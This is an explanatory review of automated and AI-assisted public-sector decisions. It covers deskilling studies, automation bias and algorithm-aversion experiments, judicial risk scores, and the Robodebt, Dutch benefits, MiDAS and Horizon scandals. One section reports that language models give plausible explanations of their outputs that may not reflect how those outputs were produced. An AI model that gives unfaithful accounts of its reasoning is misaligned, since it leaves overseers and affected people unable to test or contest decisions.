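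The guides say that reasons for rejection help to identify faults in the rules or data, but this means the department learns mainly from the mistakes its caseworkers notice. If a caseworker accepts a bad recommendation, no explanation enters the record and the rule appears to have worked. In a 2023 reply to Privacy International, quoted in the ICO's notice, the Home Office said it also tests a random sample of data from a feature or rule every year, which might catch some of these cases.

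### Losing the ability to work without the system

People who rarely decide alone may get worse at it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

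A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study wasn't randomised. The mix of patients may have changed, or the season may have made a difference.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the 36.3% was not reliably different from the original 31.9%. A study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy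 training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reported that those who had trained with AI performed better later.

The Norwegian trial is the better test of lasting skill loss because the researchers planned it in advance and removed the software. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate decline. The two studies also measured different things, and the Polish doctors' centres were still using AI in other examinations. Whether AI causes deskilling is therefore unsettled, even in colonoscopy.

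The medical evidence applies only weakly to government offices. Spotting a polyp is a quick visual task, and a laboratory can confirm the result within days. A caseworker has to interpret rules, judge whether an account is credible and write reasons, and may never learn that a decision was wrong. Slow feedback could make a decline in skill harder to notice, but the medical studies don't show whether caseworkers' skills would decline.

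An office can also lose the ability to work without AI even if its staff remain as skilled as before. Imagine 50 caseworkers who each approve 40 AI-drafted decisions a day and could write eight themselves. If the office turned the system off, its output would fall from 2,000 decisions a day to 400, and a backlog of 1,600 would build up on the first day. The office might once have had 250 caseworkers, a training course for new ones and a manual on how to assess a claim from scratch. Without them, the power to switch off the system is of little use.

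### Why a model's reasons are hard to test

At a hearing, a lawyer can ask an official which letters they read and why they believed one doctor over another, then compare the answers with notes, emails and earlier decisions. Cross-examination works as well as it does because the official has to give an account that fits evidence they don't control, and could be penalized for making one up.

If someone asks a language model why it drafted a refusal, it generates a plausible answer that may not describe the computation that produced the refusal. In a new session, the model has no record of the case beyond what someone gives it, and the supplier may have since replaced the version that drafted the refusal. No penalty deters the model from giving a false answer, and a leading question can change its answer. Nobody can reliably confirm that the reasoning a model displays before its output produced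 that output, a weakness that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identified.

An official who signs a system's draft may also be unable to fully explain the decision. Suppose the draft gives "insufficient medical evidence" as the ground for refusal. On appeal, the official can honestly explain why the draft seemed convincing, but may not know why the system recommended refusal. In Niu's account, the official can then only point back to the recommendation, so the state cannot give the person concerned a real answer.

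A model is easier to test than an official in one respect, because it can be run on the same case again without remembering the first time. An auditor can add a strong medical report to the file and run the model 100 times. If it drafts as many refusals as before, missing evidence was probably not the reason for the original refusal. But the auditor needs the original version of the model and the exact material it received, including the passages that the retrieval software selected, and a claimant will rarely have either.

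IPIC follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, so none of this applies to it. Anyone with the rules and the records could trace how it reached a recommendation. The obstacle is secrecy, which the Home Office defends by arguing that people could use the criteria to avoid enforcement.

### What a lack of recorded failures can mean

If officials approve what they cannot check and outsiders cannot test the reasons, mistakes may stay inside the office. Niu looks for signs of this in data from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, contains any incident for a country in a given year. The main predictor is the United Nations' Online Service Index (OSI), which rates digital public services. In outline, the model is

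incident(i, t) = a(i) + b × OSI(i, t−1) + c × t + error

where i is the country and t is the year. The term a(i) removes lasting differences between countries, so the model compares each country mainly with itself over time. Niu also tests whether education and skills, measured by the UN's Human Capital Index, predict growth in the share of workers with AI skills.

| Outcome | Predictor | Estimate (standard error) | Observations |
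|---|---|---|---|
| AI talent | Human capital | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incidents per million people | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |

The index runs from 0 to 1. In the linear estimate, a rise of 0.1 is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident, but this is significant only at the 10% level. The logit result is significant at the 5% level, but it relies on six countries because the method drops those that had an incident every year or never had one.

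The 80 observations contain fewer independent measurements than their number implies, because the UN publishes the index every two years and many of the annual values cannot be new. The outcome covers any AI incident in the country, including failures by private companies, and none of the variables measures how much officials rely on AI. The model in the last row cannot be limited to years with visible failures, because it has as many observations as the whole panel and at least six countries had years without an incident. Niu's interpretation of that row, that digitisation doesn't reduce the scale of failures once they become visible, requires that limit.

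Even a precise negative estimate would have several possible explanations. Digital offices may resolve complaints quietly, or suppress them, before journalists hear about them. They may also make fewer mistakes. Or reporting may have changed for unrelated reasons, such as newspapers in some countries starting to cover AI sooner than those in others. The model accounts for a steady trend shared by all ten countries, but not for a sudden rise in press interest in one of them.

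Niu acknowledges much of this and calls it "observational equivalence". An administration that hides its failures produces the same public record as one that has none. Against the optimistic reading, Niu cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which harm built up for years in highly digitised states before it became a political crisis. These cases show that a quiet record can be misleading, but not how often it is, because Niu chose cases already known to be failures.

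Independent audits could help to show whether a fall in recorded incidents reflects better systems or missed errors. Auditors could re-decide a random sample of cases each year. If they found fewer errors as recorded incidents fell, better systems would be the likelier explanation. If they found as many errors as before, the office or the press would be missing them, and complaint files could help to show which. Niu's panel contains no such audits, so its results are compatible with the Chancellor Trap but add little support for it.

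## Do officials defer to algorithmic advice, and are their decisions worse for it?

In experiments, most people reject algorithmic advice that conflicts with other evidence, and American judges often depart from risk scores. But a few agencies have recorded almost no cases of officials disagreeing with their software. In studies of judges, the scores have changed the quality of decisions little, if at all. The effect on the quality of most other officials' decisions is unknown.

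Officials can rely too much or too little on algorithmic advice, and armed forces have made both mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot missile's identification system failed, and its crews were used to relying on the automated settings. This is a form of automation bias. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Officials can also show selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits their existing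 beliefs or stereotypes.

### The Dutch school experiments

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports the most direct test on civil servants. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch high school that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for predicted performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

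The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. People may defer to any confident expert, so without the consultant group, following the score would not show special trust in algorithms.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
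| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. None of the three studies found automation bias in the sense of people trusting an algorithm more than equivalent human advice.

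The task made it easy to disagree with the score, though, because the contrary evidence sat next to it in a small table and nobody had other cases waiting. Participants may also have underrated the score, since they overrode it about nine times in ten even though it was 95% accurate, but the scenario had no right answer to check their decisions against.

To test for selective adherence, the researchers sometimes gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. In the second study, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher, compared with 8.6% when the name was typically Dutch. The result is fragile because it passes the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, or 0.083 two-sided). The researchers had planned a one-sided test because they expected a difference in that direction.

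Most of the difference also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group the dismissal rate rose from 6.2% to 12.9% with the Moroccan-Dutch name, while in the algorithm group it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The sample is too small to establish that the groups really differed, but the study is better evidence of prejudice in how people use advice generally than of a problem specific to algorithms.

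The pattern reversed among civil servants, of whom 5.0% dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% dismissed the Dutch one. They took the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used a risk algorithm that took nationality into account. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them warier of both algorithms and discrimination.

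Some of the data fit this explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants. That difference could be chance, although a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. The civil servants may also have given the answer that looked least prejudiced, especially since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. If the scandal made them cautious, the caution could wear off, and nobody measured how long it lasted.

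### Identifying aircraft with help

Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers interpret this to mean that novices are averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot use it sensibly.

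That interpretation goes beyond the measurement, because the curve shows who relied on the advice but not whose reliance was excessive. Changing a wrong answer to a right one is good use of advice. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, about what guessing would produce, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to accept a recommendation.

The later study measures mistakes more directly. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features.

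Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

These figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, wrong advice changed roughly one in nine of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the public's.

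West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar, and were much better at the task. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. In the same analysis, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would accept wrong advice, which gives little support to their explanation.

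The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the denominator seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, and keeping an answer that the AI has just confirmed is not a rejection of its advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people playing five easier rounds each would have received it about 1,560 times in total, which is close to the 1,592 rounds reported for the public.

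### Judges and risk scores

More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. It uses age and eight other factors, mostly from the defendant's criminal record. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation on bail.

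*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the recommendation for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge, who had a police account of the incident in every case, then decided whether to require cash bail or accept a signed promise to return to court.

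Because the researchers knew the recommendation in all 1,891 cases, they could see how often the judge agreed with it by coincidence. The figures below come from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the trial.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
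| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool did not recommend it | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. The overall use of cash bail barely changed because the judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, so the total alone would not have revealed the influence.

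Whether the decisions improved is harder to establish. If the judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a promise. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this with the randomisation. Count a decision as an error if the judge accepts a promise from someone who then misses court, or requires bail from someone who would have returned anyway. The error rate is then

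error = B + (S − G)

where B is the share of all arrested people whom the judge releases on a promise and who miss court, G is the share released on a promise who return, and S is the share who would return if everyone were released this way. S is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average. It therefore cancels when one subtracts one group's error rate from the other's:

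change in error = change in B − change in G

In Imai and colleagues' counts, B rose from 23.1% to 23.3% and G fell from 51.6% to 51.1%, so the error rate rose by less than one point. By a simple calculation, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The trial gives no sign that the tool helped, but it could have missed a moderate improvement or harm.

Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, with no substantial effect on racial differences. Both analyses use interim data from the first year of cases.

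Observational studies also suggest that algorithmic advice has limited influence, but they show more signs of selective adherence. In 2011, Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that more defendants were released at first, but that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) likewise found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

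Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia. Defendants with high risk scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review is not exhaustive and relies mainly on American studies. American judges may find it easier to disagree with a score than a junior caseworker would, because they have high status and wide discretion and hear from lawyers on both sides.

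### Agencies that record almost no overrides

Caseworkers don't always defer to algorithmic advice either. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot, published in 2009, that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool recommending the best programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could receive. Counsellors could change the category, but *Profiling the unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept the automated score in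 about 95% of cases.

The choice of cases could explain much of the difference between these rates and the results of the Dutch experiments, in which about nine people in ten rejected the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made the score conflict with the written evidence every time, to see which one people would believe. In an ordinary office the two may rarely conflict. If they conflict in 2% of cases, and officials side with the other evidence in 80% of those, the office will record overrides in only 1.6% of its cases, even though its officials are quite willing to disagree with the score.

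Working conditions probably matter too. A counsellor with a full waiting room has less time to look for contrary evidence than a survey participant with three short evaluations. An official who overrides the system may also face extra paperwork and a greater risk of blame. The school experiment had none of these pressures. Its participants also knew they were in a study, which may have encouraged them to read carefully.

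Long use of an accurate system could also produce deference that a single session would not. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Most research on automation bias comes from fields such as aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day. The Dutch participants had never used the score before. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

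None of this shows why Polish counsellors changed so few categories. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to vary the workload or the override form and see whether the override rate changed.

An override rate can also make a tool seem more or less influential than it is. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and in 70% when the judge could not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about six points net, less than the low override rate might suggest. The recommendation still influenced decisions, even though the judge departed from it in about a quarter of the cases in which it was visible.

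Some disagreement may also go unrecorded. A counsellor who disagrees with a category could change answers on the questionnaire until the formula produces a different one, and the computer would record that the counsellor accepted the result. The Polish and Spanish figures are good reasons to investigate further, but they cannot show that the software determined officials' decisions, because we don't know what officials would have decided without it.

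### Are people the worse judges?

Deference would be less worrying if algorithms were usually right where people were wrong. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for this. It trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases in New York City and simulated letting the model choose whom to jail. In the simulation, the model could reduce failures to appear in court by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

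These are large gains, but they depend on what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. Kleinberg and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more people than others. If courts assign cases roughly at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers can then use the model to select which of the defendants released by lenient judges to jail, and compare the outcomes with those of stricter judges.

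This works only if the judges' cases are comparable and defendants with the same recorded features carry similar risks. A judge may have information missing from the model's data, such as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples of a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse. Such details could improve the judge's prediction or distract the judge from the facts that matter.

The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the model, but the Virginia study shows why they might not. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. This leniency looks like a prediction error if only reoffending counts, but many judges regard young people as less blameworthy. Some of the gain from overruling judges may therefore come from ignoring a purpose that they were right, or at least entitled, to pursue. This objection is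 weaker for bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court.

In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. They also tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it did worse than the judge too.

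The two results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate constant and asked whether the model could choose better than judges whom to release. In Dane County, the tool had a stricter cut-off than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases when the judge required it in about 25%. Most people return to court, so a stricter cut-off means more unnecessary bail. The PSA might rank people by risk as well as the judge does and still do worse in this comparison because someone set its cut-off too low. The New York model was also much more complex than a nine-factor score, so its gains may not carry over to the simpler tools that most courts use.

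The rankings are only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court or reoffend than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Another review, of nine sentencing tools, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

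A tool with these limits could still do better than an unaided official, because people can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences in the strength of individual claims seem unlikely to fully explain such a large gap between judges at the same court.

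Applying one score to every case would remove such differences between judges, but it would not establish which grant rate was right. A score trained on past decisions would reproduce some average of them. Bail scores are easier to check because a court can later see whether the people it released returned to court. An asylum office seldom learns what happened to the applicants it refused, so it has much less evidence about whether the official or the score was more accurate.

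## What happened when governments automated decisions in the past?

Public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain have each accused thousands of people of fraud, theft or owing money, based on what a computer system calculated or flagged. Many of the accusations were false. The systems were mostly simple. The errors lasted because officials defended the results, expected the accused to disprove them and dismissed warnings. Courts, journalists and inquiries eventually forced a reversal in all four cases, though in Britain that took about 20 years.

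### False debts from averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, searched for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax office figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The computer spread the total evenly over the fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported and treated any excess as undeclared income.

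Take someone who earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Their income for the year is A$16,900, and the average is

16,900 / 26 = 650

The computer therefore records A$650 in each fortnight on benefit and finds 13 × 650 = A$8,450 of income that the person seems to have hidden. Suppose that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule). The apparent debt is then

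13 × 0.5 × (650 − 150) = A$3,250

although the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates what they earned while working, but they claimed no benefit in those fortnights, so that error does nothing to offset the false debt.

Income averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, explains in Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients don't have steady earnings, and that the method works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

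Before Robodebt began, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence that averaging produced inaccurate debts. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amounts, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This should have ruled out averaging as the only evidence for a debt, although some of the differences may have been small and the figure does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. Officials had seldom used averaging before the scheme, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed and other information suggested that the result was reliable.

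Lawyers also objected. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaged income might be inconsistent with the legislation. A colleague repeated the objection more strongly in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from its brief to the minister, Scott Morrison. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet.

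Recipients then had to disprove the debts with payslips or bank statements, some of them years old because the scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the scheme continued. In the commission's view, the unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, when the government chose to attack its critics in the media. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, and conceded a test case in the Federal Court that same month.

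The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked it to at least three suicides. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total redress to about A$2.4 billion. Most of that, A$1.76 billion, is debt the government refunded or cancelled.

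The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called on agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions for expert scrutiny, and proposed a body with the power to audit them. That body did not yet exist when IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* appeared in 2024.

Accountability for individuals has also been slow. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people the inquiry had referred to it. Its inspector then criticised its commissioner for not fully removing himself from that decision, as The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell* describes. A new investigation heard 39 witnesses in private and ended with a 445-page report in March 2026. A hostile opinion piece, Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed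 us all*, complains that the report all but exonerated Morrison and the former head of Human Services.

### A harsh rule and a risk model in the Netherlands

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent could not document paying their full share, the authority generally demanded the entire year's benefit back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

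A parent might receive €10,000 towards a bill of €11,000 and be able to prove paying only €800 of the remaining €1,000. Under the strict rule, the parent must repay all €10,000. If the benefit were reduced in proportion to the unproven €200, the parent would repay about €182.

The risk model, which took nationality into account, helped choose which applications staff examined. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) lists the scandal among failures of algorithmic decision-making, which is fair but incomplete. The model could make a family with a foreign nationality more likely to be investigated, but the rule turned a minor gap in the paperwork into a ruinous debt. It would have done the same to any family that staff had picked by hand.

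The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of these families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits department, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Parents and their lawyers kept pressing, and journalists and members of parliament took up the case. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of the compensation programme and signed its progress report in February 2026.

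The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) says that about 69,600 parents had applied and that the programme had recognised 43,753 of them as victims by the end of 2025. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Figures from the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, show that these payments came to more than €1.7 billion. The Dutch government aims to finish the financial compensation, including claims for additional damage, by the end of 2027.

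The compensation programme also shows that a brief look at a file is a poor substitute for reconstructing what happened. About 14,740 parents, a third of those eventually recognised, did not qualify at the programme's first, brief assessment. They were recognised only after a fuller review, in which staff had more time and information and heard the parent's own account. The figure does not show that the staff were careless, because a first check designed to release money quickly will miss some complicated cases.

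### Fraud findings without a caseworker

Michigan went further than the Dutch. From late 2013, its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which MiDAS inferred when the claimant's information did not match the employer's or when the claimant did not answer an online questionnaire in time. Someone who had found work and stopped checking their account could therefore be judged to have committed fraud because they did not reply. Claimants who sued also alleged that the system spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same error as in Robodebt.

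The unemployment agency's fraud penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people had been fined tens of thousands of dollars. The auditors concluded that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it accused people of fraud.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases by mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specified that the 93% applied only to findings the computer had made, so multiplying the two numbers would overstate the harm. The state also reviewed about 28,000 other fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*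 (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

Staff probably handled more of the second group, which may have prevented some errors, but a great many remained. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. A reversed fraud finding does not always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money, since an honest mistake can also cause an overpayment.

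In the autumn of 2015, about two years after the system went live, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. A lawsuit led to wider reforms in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement. According to Bridge Michigan, the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people, so the settlement averages about $500 each, before legal costs and on top of earlier refunds.

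### The Post Office's missing money

Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded transactions in British post office branches from 1999. It made no decisions about people, but when its figures showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. Many paid the shortfall from their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

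The mistaken inference was that a shortfall on the screen meant missing cash. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust, and for most branches on most days it probably was. That is weak evidence about the branches that showed a shortfall. Suppose that in one year 12 of 12,000 subpostmasters steal money and that software errors create large false shortfalls in another 24 branches. The software has then avoided serious errors in 99.8% of branches, yet two thirds of the people under suspicion are innocent. (The numbers are invented.)

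Defendants could do little to test the figures because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters complained from the early years, and many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, has since concluded that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*.

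A civil case by 555 claimants defeated the Post Office's defence. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch records remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021. After a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry, Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

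More than £1.2 billion has been paid to 9,100 people, and the deadline for new claims to one of the main schemes was 31 January 2026, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. As of July 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume of its final report, which covers compensation and the human impact. The police are waiting for the remaining volumes before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

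### Why the errors lasted

| | Burden of proof | Human review | Internal dissent | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recipients had to find old payslips or bank statements | Little or none before a debt notice | Lawyers warned in 2014 and 2015 | Letters did not explain the debt |
| Dutch benefits | Parents had to document their share of the costs | Staff examined the files but applied the strict rule | A lawyer warned in 2017 | Some parents received their files with pages blacked out |
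| MiDAS | Silence could count as fraud | None in the automated cases | Little on public record | Notices gave unclear reasons |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters had to explain shortfalls | Investigators and prosecutors relied on the figures | A barrister warned in 2013 | Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records |

Placing the burden of proof on the accused made life hard for them and also hid the error rate. Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 false debt notices, and 300 people find the documents to disprove them. If the agency counts only successful challenges as errors, it will believe it was right 70% of the time. Many of the 700 people whose notices it wrongly counts as correct will be those least able to keep records or get advice.

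People reviewed decisions in two of the four cases but did not prevent the harm in either. Dutch staff could see that a parent was missing one receipt, but the rule required them to reclaim everything. Post Office investigators could interview a subpostmaster for hours without learning anything about the software. Human review is an effective check only if the reviewer has some evidence from outside the system and permission to act on it.

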